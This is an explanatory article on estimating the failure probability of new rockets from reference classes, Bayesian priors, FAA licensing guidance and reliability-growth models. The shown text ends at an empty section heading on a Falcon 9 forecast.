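# Estimating the Success Probability of Engineered Systems with No Operational History

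## What a success probability means for a system that has never been used

Reliability engineering studies how likely a machine is to do its job without failing, and most of its figures come from service records. An airline, for example, can divide the number of its engines that have stopped in flight by the total hours its engines have run. A new rocket or crewed capsule has no such record, yet people must decide before its first flight whether to launch it, insure it or ride in it. They use statistics to estimate its probability of success from indirect evidence, mainly the history of similar vehicles, ground tests and engineering analysis.

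The failure probability, p, is the chance that one flight, mission or use of the system fails, and the success probability is 1 − p. *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate* (Adams, 2017), a note for NASA engineers, distinguishes p from a failure rate, which counts failures per hour or per year. A probability always applies to a stated attempt or period. For example, land that floods on average once in 100 years has a failure rate of 0.01 a year, and the probability of at least one flood there in ten years is about 9.5%.

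### Who needs the number

A launch company cannot get permission to fly without estimating its rocket's failure probability, because the rules limit the risk to the public. The eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, the online text of the US launch rules, allows a launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is no more than 1 × 10⁻⁴, or one casualty per ten thousand such launches. The chance that any particular member of the public becomes a casualty may not exceed one in a million. To calculate the expected number of casualties, the analyst multiplies the probability of each type of failure by the average number of casualties it would cause, then adds the products. Suppose a rocket would injure or kill an average of one person per thousand failures. If the failure probability p is 0.1, the expected number of casualties equals the limit. If p is 1/3, it is more than three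 times the limit, and the operator has to change the trajectory or clear more of the area below.

Insurers need p to set a price. Ignoring costs and profit, a fair premium for a launch is p times the insured value, so a satellite worth $100 million should cost $10 million to insure at p = 0.1. In practice, rates depend on the rocket and its recent record. Slingshot Aerospace's *Space insurance* (2025) reports that launch rates fell for reliable rockets such as the Falcon 9 in the first half of 2025 and rose for India's PSLV after a recent failure. Underwriters have no such record for a rocket that has never flown. Taylor Wessing's *Launch plus 1 satellite insurance* describes pricing without a history of failures as extremely difficult and adds that many insurers limit how much of this business they will take. Their willingness changes with the market, though. Gallagher's *Space Insurance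 Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found insurers short of premium income and more willing to take on new technology than before, which suggests that the price of a first flight reflects competition as well as estimates of p.

For crewed flight, NASA sets longer-term safety goals as well as safety thresholds, which are the greatest risk to the crew it will tolerate on a given type of mission. It had to consider how much risk was tolerable for Artemis II, which took people past the Moon for the first time in over fifty years (Morgan Lewis, *Satellite and Spacecraft Insurance*, 2026). *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019) warns against judging whether a vehicle is safe enough only by comparing its calculated risk with such a threshold. The calculation depends on its assumptions, and an analyst who needs to reach a target may have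 given the design credit for marginal capabilities.

### Three meanings of failure

These users do not all mean the same thing by "failure", and their probabilities can differ a good deal for the same vehicle.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, cares about danger to people on the ground. Under its rules, a flight fails if the vehicle does not complete a phase of normal flight. It also fails if anything abnormal shows that a stage or its debris could come down outside the normal range of trajectories, on this mission or a future one of similar capability. A satellite owner cares about loss of mission, meaning the flight did not achieve its purpose. Loss of crew means the people aboard died.

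The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft guide for launch companies, describes a rocket that underperforms badly and strays outside its normal trajectory but still reaches the intended orbit because its payload is light. The satellite's owner would call the flight a success, but the FAA counts it as a failure because the same fault with a heavier payload could have dropped the vehicle outside the hazard areas. If the payload had been a crewed capsule, the crew would have survived. After this one flight, the observed failure frequency is therefore 0 out of 1 for the mission and 1 out of 1 for public safety.

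A mission can also fail without any danger to the public, as when every piece of hardware follows its planned path but the satellite does not work on arrival. The asteroid probe Odin may be an example. Its controllers lost contact soon after launch, and Slingshot Aerospace lists a $3 million insurance claim for it. In the familiar crewed case, Apollo 13 failed to land on the Moon but its three astronauts survived.

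Loss of crew is normally less likely than loss of mission, since a crew can survive a failed flight. If a rocket fails once in 50 flights and an escape system saves the crew nine times out of ten, a crew is lost once in 500 flights. Boyer (2018), an overview of NASA's risk assessment methods, lists the two as separate outcomes. Historical data often don't separate outcomes this clearly. In the NASA launch database that Cross (2018) describes, covering 1980 to 2017, a failure can be the loss of either the mission or the vehicle. The underpowered rocket with the light payload could easily appear there as a success, so anyone who takes a failure count from such a source should check that it includes the failures they care about.

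### Frequency and degree of belief

Even with failure settled, it is not obvious what "a 10% chance of failure" means for a flight that will happen once.

One interpretation defines probability as a frequency, the share of cases in which the event occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that if only cases observed so far count, a coin that has never been tossed has no probability of landing heads, and a coin tossed once has a probability of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. By the same reasoning, a rocket has no probability of success before its first flight and a probability of either 0 or 1 after it.

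Some frequentists reply that the probability is the proportion of successes that would emerge if the trials went on for ever. This works reasonably well for coins, but for a rocket it requires an endless series of first flights of the same design, with nobody learning from the failures, which is not how engineers run a programme. A more practical reply is to use the record of a reference class, the set of past systems that resemble the new one. US rules for new launchers rely on this idea. But a rocket's first launch belongs to many classes at once. It may also be a first flight by an inexperienced company or a first flight with a new engine, and the failure frequency differs between these groups. Estimating a person's chance of living to 80 raises the same problem, because the answer depends on whether one counts men, non-smokers or professors.

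The other answer treats a probability as a degree of belief. On the traditional account, giving a flight a failure probability of 1/3 means regarding $1 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $3 if the flight fails. This makes sense even for an event that happens only once. The beliefs must be consistent, because a person whose betting prices break the rules of probability can be sold a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But consistency is a weak requirement, since an engineer who is 99.99% sure that a badly built rocket will work can still be consistent. The philosopher Frank Ramsey thought that good habits of belief should also match frequencies in the world. Of all the flights to which a forecaster gives a 10% chance of failure, about one in ten should fail. This can be checked only for a method applied to many vehicles, not for a single flight.

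Engineers tend to use both ideas together. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, drew a "state of knowledge" curve for the frequency with which a space vehicle would be lost. The horizontal axis shows that frequency, from 10⁻⁴ to 1. The curve's height shows how strongly the evidence supports each value, and its width shows how unsure the analysts are. The mathematics below likewise treats p like a frequency and uses a distribution over p to express belief about it.

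### Updating on flights

A Bernoulli trial is an attempt with two possible outcomes, here success and failure. If n flights are independent and each has the same failure probability p, the chance of seeing exactly k failures follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures in n flights) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If each flight has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the probability of n flights with no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. But engineers fix faults between flights, which changes p, and a shared design flaw can cause several flights to fail, so they are not independent.

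The formula runs from p to the results, whereas an estimator knows the results and wants p. Bayesian statistics makes the reversal by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over p that someone holds before seeing the system's own results. The posterior is that distribution after updating: multiply the prior, at every value of p, by the probability of the observed results at that value, then rescale so that the total is 1. Botts (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics*, an introduction for reliability engineers, uses the standard choice of prior, the beta distribution. Written for the failure probability, its density is proportional to

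pᵅ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹

with mean α/(α + β). Since the prior and the binomial formula are both powers of p and 1 − p, multiplying them just adds the exponents. After k failures in n flights the posterior is another beta distribution, with α + k in place of α and β + n − k in place of β. Its mean,

(α + k) / (α + β + n),

is also the probability that the next flight fails.

The parameters α and β can be read as counts of imagined failures and successes that the estimator has already seen. The larger they are, the less new data changes the prior. With α = 2 and β = 3, the mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.04. With α = 20 and β = 30, the mean is still 0.4, but the variance is below 0.005, and a few flights will hardly change the mean.

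For a rocket that has flown once and succeeded, n = 1 and k = 0. A uniform prior, with α = β = 1, treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The chance of one success is 1 − p, so the posterior density is 2(1 − p), and its mean is 1/3. The Jeffreys prior, with α = β = 1/2, puts more weight near 0 and 1, and statisticians often use it when they have little information. It gives a posterior mean of 0.5/2, or 1/4. The raw frequency, failures divided by flights, is 0.

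| Record | Raw frequency | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flights | undefined | 50% | 50% |
| 1 success | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| 10 successes | 0% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 100 successes | 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 20 flights, 2 failures | 10% | 11.9% | 13.6% |

After one successful flight, a rocket's observed failure rate is zero. That would imply a fair insurance premium of zero, so the raw frequency is useless here. Adams notes that analysts commonly use the Jeffreys formula when the failure count is zero. That formula gives a failure probability of 1/4, while a uniform prior gives 1/3. The difference changes the fair premium on a $100 million satellite by about $8 million, and the flight result can't settle which prior to use. Assuming nothing about the failure probability p doesn't settle it either, because a prior that is uniform over p is not uniform over p², the chance of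 two failures in a row.

Priors in real use differ far more than these two. Botts finds no consistent choice of prior in reliability studies and cites three whose means, restated as failure probabilities, are 25%, 10% and about 2%. For the rocket with one success, these priors give a failure probability of 20%, 8.9% or 1.7% on the next flight. The analysts chose them for other systems, presumably with reason, but here the same data produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than ten. After one flight, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, so the useful debate is about where the prior came from.

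### Estimates and bounds

All the figures so far are estimates, meaning single best values for p. An upper bound is instead a claim that p is no higher than some value, and a lower bound is a claim that p is no lower than some value.

Classical statistics offers bounds without a prior, in the form of confidence limits. A confidence limit is a bound computed from data by a procedure that errs no more often than a stated rate. For n flights without failure, the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

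(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After one successful flight, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 0.95. A rocket that fails 19 times out of 20 still has a one in 20 chance of succeeding on its first flight, so one success cannot exclude it at this confidence level. Youngblood and Dezfuli say that one success shows only that the reliability is not zero. The 95% describes how often the procedure is right over many uses, not a degree of belief about this rocket. A bound on belief requires a prior. Under the uniform prior, one success gives a 95% probability that the rocket's failure probability p is below 0.78.

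An upper limit of 0.95 on the failure probability p means only that the data have not yet ruled out a bad rocket; it is not evidence that the rocket is bad. The same data do not rule out an excellent rocket either, because the lower confidence limit after a success is 0. More successes reduce the upper limit, but the lower limit stays at 0 even after a thousand of them. Only a failure can raise the lower limit, and if the one flight so far had failed, the 95% lower limit on p would be 0.05.

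Arguing that a vehicle is safe enough to launch requires an upper bound on its failure probability p, or equivalently a lower bound on its success probability, while arguing that it is too dangerous requires a lower bound on p. A high upper bound does not provide that lower bound. Before any failure has occurred, a lower bound above zero has to come from the prior. Under the uniform prior, 95% of the belief lies above p = 0.05 before the first flight, and one success reduces that lower bound to about 0.025.

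The cautious end of a range also depends on the decision. The FAA guide gives the example of a two-stage rocket whose failures divide evenly between the stages, give or take ten percentage points. When the rocket launches from Vandenberg in California, the public is more exposed during the first stage, so a cautious analyst assigns 60% of failures to that stage. If the same rocket launches from Cape Canaveral in Florida, the cautious figure for the first stage is 40%, based on the same data, because the public is more exposed during the second stage.

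## Priors taken from earlier launches of similar vehicles

For a rocket that has flown once or not at all, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, and US launch rules specify what evidence the prior must use. Under Section 450.131 of eCFR's *Part 450—Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020), the launch company's estimate for any vehicle or stage with fewer than two flights must account for the outcomes of all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once the vehicle has flown twice, the company must account for all of its flights in a statistically valid way, including mishaps and anomalies. The FAA (2026) announced in March that it would now do all its launch licensing under these rules.

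The regulation doesn't define "similar circumstances", so companies consult the FAA's guidance. They may follow it or use another method that the agency accepts.

### The 2005 method

The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) gives a complete method simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a company that has never launched anything successfully wants a licence for its first rocket.

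The analyst first needs a set of similar vehicles. The guide lists five grounds for similarity: the design, the way the company developed and tested the rocket, the team's experience, the company's results with similar vehicles, and the country. There were too few new rockets to sort by all five, but a joint FAA and Air Force working group that examined first and second launches found that the results depended greatly on the developer's experience. Worldwide, from 1980 to 2002, developers with no earlier success failed in 8 of 11 launches, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18.

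A developer counts as "experienced" here if it has produced at least one vehicle with a demonstrated failure probability of 33% or less. This is a low bar, since the guide's table shows that a rocket qualifies with two successes in two launches, or three in four.

The next step is to turn the count into a failure probability. The raw frequencies are 73% and 28%, but the guide uses something more cautious, the upper end of a 60% two-sided confidence interval. For k failures in n flights, that is the value of p that solves

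Σ (i = 0 to k) [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.20

At this value of p, a class of n flights would produce k or fewer failures only 20% of the time. The matching lower limit excludes another 20%, leaving the 60% between them. The solution is p = 0.857 for k = 8 and n = 11, and p = 0.404 for k = 5 and n = 18. The new company would therefore use 0.86 for its first two flights, and an experienced developer would use 0.40, unless the FAA agreed to an adjustment.

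For a rocket that causes an average of one casualty per thousand failures, these numbers imply a public risk of almost nine times and four times the legal limit, so both companies would have to expose fewer people.

According to the guide's notes, there is a 20% chance that the true failure probability exceeds the upper limit, but a confidence limit can't establish that without a prior. Outside reviewers found that parts of the method depart from strict classical statistics, but they also concluded that the data were too scarce to apply the strict theory in full.

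After two flights, the analyst drops the similar vehicles and looks up the rocket's own record in a table of failure probabilities. The table's values are the midpoints of 60% intervals or, for a record with no failures, half of the 80% one-sided upper limit. Two successes give 0.28, one success and one failure give 0.50, and two failures give 0.72. The newcomer's estimated failure probability thus falls from 0.86 to 0.28 after two successful flights. Part of that fall comes from switching from an upper limit to a midpoint, but most of it comes from discarding the other newcomers' record. If the analyst instead added the two successes to the 11 earlier launches and applied the Jeffreys formula, the estimate would be 0.61.

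The FAA could adjust the figure within the table's limits if it had good reason. A failure that revealed poor quality control might count for more, and an effective repair might justify a lower estimate. The guide also allows for operating conditions. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, for instance, hot gas had leaked past the boosters' O-ring seals more often at some temperatures than at others, so a single failure probability for all weather would have hidden that difference.

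This flexibility was a reaction to an October 2000 FAA proposal, which would have given every launch vehicle a fixed failure probability of 0.31 for its first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15, then used the vehicle's own failure frequency. The 2005 guide calls that method rigid. A rocket with ten straight successes would still have been assigned 0.31, whereas the guide's table gives 0.07. A new company's first rocket would also have been assigned 0.31, although such companies had failed in 8 of 11 attempts.

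### What makes two rockets similar

Twenty years later, the FAA returned to the question at much greater length in its draft circular 450.131-1, dated August 2025. The FAA invited comments until 24 September in a Federal Register notice, *Probability of Failure* (2025). In April 2026 the circular was not on the FAA's list of final guidance, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, so its contents are best read as a proposal.

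The FAA draft begins by defining a new vehicle, since this determines whether a company can use its own record. A rocket is new if it has a significantly larger structure, a different kind of control system or a new developer, but not if the company has only changed a joint design or refined a guidance algorithm. Falcon 9 counts as a significant change from Falcon 1, as does each version of Falcon 9 from the one before. A rocket assembled entirely from stages that have already flown may get only partial credit for their history if they have never flown together.

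The draft groups its criteria for choosing similar vehicles under three headings. The first covers the vehicle's propellants, boosters, control system and flight history, and how much of its technology has already worked elsewhere. The second is the approach to reliability. Outsiders rarely see a competitor's hazard analysis, so the draft suggests indirect signs, such as the design standards a rocket met, whether an independent organisation reviewed it, and whether it carried people, expensive satellites or only a test payload. The third is the organisation, including its experience, its staff turnover, and the maturity and authority of its safety programme.

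According to the section on reliability, vehicles developed with a "fail fast, fail forward" approach generally fail more often in their initial flights than vehicles from traditional government programmes, where the developer tries to remove weaknesses before launch. This is to be expected, because a company that plans to find faults in flight leaves more of them in the rocket for the first launch. It may well have a better rocket after ten flights, but an analyst estimating p for the first flight should compare it with other companies that worked in the same way.

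The draft then tests whether a criterion makes a real difference. Its example covers the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators, a total of 67 flights with 19 failures. It divides these flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the vehicle used a brand-new engine.

| Group | Failures | Flights | Failure frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 14 | 71% |
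| Medium | 4 | 27 | 15% |
| Low | 5 | 26 | 19% |
| All | 19 | 67 | 28% |

The analyst plots a beta distribution for each group, using the Jeffreys prior, and checks how much the curves overlap. The high group's curve barely overlaps the others. The medium and low curves largely coincide, and the low group in fact has a higher failure frequency than the medium group, so there is no evidence here for treating those two differently.

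Chance alone is unlikely to have produced the high group. If the 19 failures were distributed at random among the 67 flights, a given group of 14 would include ten or more of them about once in 5,000 tries. This is strong evidence of a real difference, but the figure somewhat overstates it because the flights are not all independent. Both of a vehicle's first two flights can be in the data, and a bad design can cause both to fail, so 14 flights may represent only seven or eight independent pieces of evidence.

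### One rocket in five classes

The criteria still leave plenty of room for choice, so two analysts can classify the same rocket differently without either making an arithmetical mistake. For example, an established launch company with a long record of success might set up a subsidiary, staff it mostly with people new to the business, and have it build a rocket with a newly designed engine. An analyst who looks at the parent would call the developer experienced, while one who looks at the subsidiary would call it a new operator and, because the engine is also new, could put the rocket in the worst group.

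Five published counts could apply, including the figures above and a NASA count of 15 failures in 151 early flights by experienced developers (Cross and Vesely, 2018, *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*).

| Reference class | Failures / flights | Failure frequency | 60% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced developers, first two flights of new models and variants (Cross and Vesely) | 15 / 151 | 10% | 8–13% |
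| Experienced developers, 1980–2002 (FAA guide) | 5 / 18 | 28% | 18–40% |
| New operators, first two flights (FAA draft) | 19 / 67 | 28% | 23–34% |
| New operators, high group (FAA draft) | 10 / 14 | 71% | 57–83% |
| Developers with no earlier success, 1980–2002 (FAA guide) | 8 / 11 | 73% | 55–86% |

The estimate ranges from 10% to 73%, depending on which class of earlier launches the analyst uses, before anyone has examined the rocket itself. This range is wider than the statistical uncertainty within each class, so an analyst who reported only the interval for one class, say 8–13%, would omit the main source of uncertainty.

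Even the two counts for experienced developers differ by a factor of nearly three. One reason is that the NASA count includes, as new vehicles, existing rockets with a different upper stage or a new arrangement of boosters, which reuse much proven hardware. The category "a new vehicle from an experienced developer" therefore covers rather different populations in the two counts.

Much larger classes of launches are available. *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Space Launch Vehicles* (Wagenblast, 2024) covers 1,873 launches from 2000 to 2023 and reports an average annual success rate of 95%. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) counts 52 launch vehicle errors in 795 US orbital flights between 1980 and 2015, or 6.5%. A class can also be defined by country. *Space vehicle reliability assessment for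 selected medium space powers* (Norris, Bettinger and Grile, 2025) reports 51 failures in 538 launches by France, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea, or 9.5%.

These figures are precise, but they are poor priors for a first flight. Most launches in such a class belong to a few rockets that have flown many times, partly because they work. Norris and colleagues analysed 538 launches of 18 vehicles. Just over 90% of the launches succeeded, but only six of the vehicles had success rates above 90%, because the reliable families flew more often. A new rocket is much more like a vehicle family picked at random than a launch picked at random.

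### Close classes, large classes and convenient ones

An estimate from a small class of closely related vehicles depends heavily on a few results. With 14 flights, changing two failures to successes lowers the failure frequency from 71% to 57%. With 795 flights, the same change makes almost no difference, but the class mixes the space shuttle with small solid-fuelled rockets. Go and colleagues found that design and process errors occurred at a roughly constant rate over the 35 years of their data, with no sign that rockets had matured. They attributed this to the variety of vehicles in the data and to the changes makers kept making to each one. Pooling the vehicles hid any difference between new and mature ones, which someone estimating a first flight would want to know.

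The draft circular allows a middle course, in which the analyst gives each earlier flight a weight between 0 and 1 according to its similarity. Take the 14 flights of the high group at full weight and the other 53 flights, with their 9 failures, at a weight w. The estimated failure probability is then

(10 + 9w) / (14 + 53w)

This is 71% with w = 0, 56% with w = 0.1, 36% with w = 0.5, and 28% with w = 1. A weight is a reasonable way to express partial similarity, but an analyst who has no evidence for its value has only replaced a choice between two classes with a choice from a continuous range.

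That freedom matters because the person choosing usually has an interest in the answer. In the earlier example of a rocket that would cause one casualty per thousand failures, p must not exceed 0.1. Of the five classes in the table, only the NASA count gives a raw frequency within that limit, at 9.9%. One more failure, making 16 in 151, would have raised it to 10.6%, and using the 2005 guide's cautious upper limit would raise it to about 13%. A company that tried several definitions of "experienced developer" and kept the one that passed could defend each step of its calculation, but its estimate would still be biased because it had used the answer to select the method.

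Regulators face a milder form of the same problem. The working group behind the 2005 guide had five possible grounds for similarity and reported a strong effect for one of them, experience. If the 13 failures in its 29 launches were assigned at random, the 11 launches by newcomers would include eight or more of them about 2% of the time. That looks convincing for a single comparison, but the chance of a result that extreme in the best of five independent comparisons is about 11%, so on this data alone the importance of experience was only fairly well supported. The draft's later figures strengthen the case, since the operators in its high group also did far worse than the rest.

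The best protection is to settle the criteria before counting the failures. In the draft's procedure, the analyst defines the criteria and the rules for scoring outcomes, then checks whether the criteria make a difference, and only then fixes the final set of flights. The draft also requires a logical reason for each criterion, and its example of an unjustifiable one is separating flights 4, 8, 12 and 16 of a series from the others. But most launch failures are public knowledge, so an analyst who knows the history of rocketry can't choose a class without some idea of the result. It is therefore more informative to report the estimates from every reasonably defensible class and to say which one the decision relies on.

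### Letting the spread between vehicles set the prior

A hierarchical Bayesian model reduces the guesswork in combining records from different vehicles. It treats each vehicle i's failure probability pᵢ as a draw from a distribution that describes the whole population of rockets. The analyst fits that distribution to the records of all the vehicles at once. The failure probability of a rocket that hasn't flown is another draw from the same distribution, so the fitted distribution becomes its prior.

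The FAA's 2005 guide cites a 2004 article by Seth Guikema and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell as an example of a Bayesian method that could be valid for rockets with fewer than two flights. Their 2005 paper, *Probability of infancy problems for space launch vehicles*, combined Bayesian and frequentist methods to study a vehicle's first five launches.

Suppose the population follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Its mean, μ, is the chance that a new rocket fails on its first flight. The variance of p from one vehicle to another is

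μ(1 − μ) / (α + β + 1)

and the correlation between the outcomes of two flights of the same vehicle is

1 / (α + β + 1)

The correlation between the results of a rocket's first and second flights shows how much failure probability varies from rocket to rocket. If all rockets had the same failure probability, the first result would not help predict the second, and the correlation would be zero. It would be 1 if half of all rockets always worked and the other half always failed, because the first flight would then show which kind a rocket was. Real records fall between these extremes, and an analyst can estimate the correlation by comparing how often second flights fail after a failed first flight and after a successful one.

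The spread has little effect on the estimate for the first flight, but afterwards it determines how quickly the rocket's own results should replace the record of the class. The gaps between the high, medium and low groups suggest that the new operators' rockets do not all share one failure probability, so it would be a mistake to use the 19 failures in 67 flights directly as the prior, with α = 19.5 and β = 48.5. Those gaps alone correspond to a correlation between 0.2 and 0.3, although three groups are too few for a reliable estimate. A beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 2.5 has almost the same mean and a correlation of 0.22.

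A third possibility is that there are two kinds of rocket. In the draft's data, the medium and low groups together had 9 failures in 53 flights, or 17%. So suppose 78% of new operators' rockets have a failure probability of 17%, the other 22% have one of 70%, and nobody can tell which kind a given rocket is. The table gives the estimated failure probability for the next flight under each prior, assuming nobody modifies the rocket between flights.

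| Prior | No flights | 1 failure | 1 success | 5 successes | 10 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rockets alike (α = 19.5, β = 48.5) | 29% | 30% | 28% | 27% | 25% |
| Smooth spread (α = 1, β = 2.5) | 29% | 44% | 22% | 12% | 7% |
| Two kinds of rocket | 29% | 45% | 22% | 17% | 17% |

All three priors give the same failure probability before the first flight. After one failure, that probability hardly changes under the "all alike" prior but rises to about 45% under the other two. An insurer who used the "all alike" prior would charge almost the same for the second launch of a failed design as for the first. After ten successes, that insurer would charge more than three times as much as one who assumed a smooth spread.

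The second and third priors have nearly the same mean and variance, so they give similar estimates after a single flight, but the estimates diverge after several successes. Under the smooth spread, some rockets have failure probabilities close to zero, and a long run of successes is evidence that this is one of them. If there are only two kinds of rocket, the successes can show that this one is the better kind, which still fails 17% of the time. Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, warn of this sensitivity to the shape of the population distribution. A few dozen early flights can't determine the shape, so the analyst should try more than one.

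A hierarchical model can also include information about the developer. Johnson, Moosman and Cotter (2005), in *A hierarchical model for estimating the early reliability of complex systems*, added a quality index that treats experienced and inexperienced manufacturers separately within one model. Valen Johnson had developed a hierarchical approach as part of his work as an outside reviewer of the FAA's 2005 guide. The two groups of developers can have different averages and still share information, such as how much vehicles differ from one another. When a group has few launches, its estimate moves towards the overall average. As launches accumulate, the estimate depends more on the group's own results.

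With this approach, the data determine the compromise between small and large classes. Someone still has to decide which vehicles belong in the model and whether the new rocket is a fair draw from that population, and the subsidiary with the experienced parent would be as hard to classify as before.

### Checking the class against results

Once a rocket has failed a couple of times, the FAA's draft has a quick check on whether the method was too optimistic. It takes the number of flights between the two most recent failures, N, and the failure probability predicted for the latest one, P. The company should consider revising its method if

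N < 1 / (1.5 × P)

With P = 8%, the right-hand side is 8.3. A rocket that failed on flights 10 and 40 would pass, while one that failed on flights 10 and 15 would not.

The check is quite sensitive. If the true failure probability is exactly 8%, the next failure comes within eight flights 49% of the time, so even an accurate method would trigger a review after about half of all failures. The draft describes the check as a checkpoint, and it should have no more weight than that. It also detects only estimates that are too optimistic. When P is above two thirds, the right-hand side is below 1 and no pair of failures can trigger a review. A company that used the 73% class could therefore never trigger one, however wrong the class was, and a company whose estimate was far too pessimistic would find out only from a long run of successes.

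Applying the FAA's 2005 baseline of 0.86 to the 67 flights in its draft's example would have predicted about 58 failures, but only 19 occurred. The baseline is a deliberately cautious limit, but the raw frequency of 73% would also have predicted far too many, about 49. The populations aren't identical, since some of the draft's new operators had built rockets before. The raw frequency does fit the high group, where ten of 14 flights failed, about as many as a 73% rate would predict. The fixed 0.31 that the FAA abandoned as too rigid is close to the average for the whole set, 28%, but far too low for the high group.

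The maiden flights of 2025 allow a small test on rockets newer than the guide. Four new orbital launchers came from companies that had never reached orbit. Blue Origin's New Glenn succeeded in January, but Isar Aerospace's Spectrum, Gilmour Space's Eris and Innospace's Hanbit-Nano all failed during ascent. Two others, LandSpace's Zhuque-3 and the Chinese state-built Long March 12A, came from developers with earlier orbital successes, and both reached orbit in December.

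| Developer | Reached orbit | Failed | Failure frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reached orbit before | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Earlier orbital success | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Three failures in four flights is consistent with the 73% class. That result has a probability of 42% if the failure probability p is 0.73 and 6% if p = 0.28, so it is between six and seven times as probable under the higher figure, which is moderate evidence. The one success, New Glenn, fits the draft's way of sorting operators, because Blue Origin had flown a suborbital rocket for years and New Glenn's first-stage engine had already flown on another company's launcher. The two successes by experienced developers are much weaker evidence. Two successes in a row have a probability of 81% if p = 0.10 and 52% if p = 0.28, so they barely help to distinguish between the NASA figure and the FAA's older one.

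The tally also depends on what counts as a failure. New Glenn, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A all lost their boosters during recovery attempts. Those losses make no difference to the owner of a satellite on board, but under the FAA's draft, a reusable booster's landing burn is a phase of flight and the unplanned loss of a vehicle is a failure. The analyst scores the failure in the phase where it happened. An estimate for ascent would therefore use three failures in six flights, and one that included the booster's return would use six.

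## Reliability growth: how failure rates fall as faults are found and fixed

The calculations so far have treated a rocket as the same machine on every flight. In practice, engineers look for the cause of each failure and change the design, so the failure probability p should fall, which is called reliability growth. *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems* (Hall, 2008) divides reliability growth into discovering a failure mode (one particular way the system can fail), analysing it and correcting it effectively.

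US defence programmes use a routine called "test, analyze, and fix". Engineers run the system until something fails, trace the cause, make a change and test again. AI developers do something similar when they test a model for harmful behaviour and then retrain it. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review for the US Department of Defense, explains that the early rounds bring the largest gains because the most likely faults tend to appear first, and fixing them removes the most risk.

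Suppose a rocket has one fault that destroys it on 20% of flights and twenty rarer faults that each destroy it on 1%. Its total failure probability is 35%. Over five flights, the common fault has a 67% chance of appearing at least once, while any particular rare fault has a 5% chance. Fixing the common fault cuts the total to 18%. Each later repair removes at most one percentage point, and engineers typically wait much longer for any particular rare fault to appear so they can fix it.

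### Duane's line and the power law

In 1964 J. T. Duane analyzed test records for aircraft accessories. Each time a unit failed, he divided the total test time by the number of failures so far to get the average time between failures. When he plotted these averages against total test time on logarithmic axes, the points fell close to a straight line.

NIST's *Duane plots*, a page in a US government handbook of engineering statistics, analyzes a 1,500-hour test with eight failures, the first at 33 hours and the last at 1,499. The average time between failures, measured from the start of the test, rose from 33 hours to 187. Half the failures came in the first 347 hours, so the final average understates the equipment's reliability by the end. The line through the plotted averages has a slope of 0.437, and dividing the final average by 1 − 0.437 gives a mean time between failures of 333 hours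 at the end of the test.

The slope measures how fast the system is improving. According to NIST, almost every improvement programme has a slope between 0.3, for a minimally effective one, and 0.6, which is close to the best anyone achieves.

Larry Crow gave Duane's line a probabilistic form in 1974, and the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised it, so engineers call it the Crow-AMSAA model. The number of failures is random, but its expected value follows a power law. For a rocket, the analyst can count flights instead of hours:

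expected failures through flight n = λ · nᵝ

Here β is 1 minus Duane's slope and has nothing to do with the β of the beta distribution. Reliability is growing if β is below 1, constant if β equals 1 and declining if β is above 1. The failure probability of flight n is the expected number of failures through that flight minus the expected number through the flight before:

pₙ = λ · [nᵝ − (n − 1)ᵝ]

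The table uses λ = 0.5. Its outer columns cover the range of slopes that NIST considers normal.

| Flight | β = 0.7 (slow growth) | β = 0.5 | β = 0.4 (fast growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.013 |

With β = 0.5, the failure probability is close to 0.25/√n after the first few flights, so halving it takes four times as many flights. Reaching 1% takes about 625 flights, with 12 or 13 failures on average.

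On the first flight the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of β, so the failure probability is λ itself, and the vehicle has no flights yet from which to estimate it. ReliaWiki's *Duane Model*, a reliability engineering reference, notes that an analyst can fit the model's two parameters to existing data but has no theory from which to derive them in advance. For a new rocket, λ therefore has to come from a reference class or some other prior, which is difficult to choose. Because λ multiplies every value on the curve, an error in it carries through to later flights. Starting from the 10% class of earlier launches gives a failure probability of 0.5% on flight 100, and starting from the 73% class gives 3.7%. Only the vehicle's own results can resolve that difference, by showing that one of the starting values was wrong.

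### The Falcon 9 forecast

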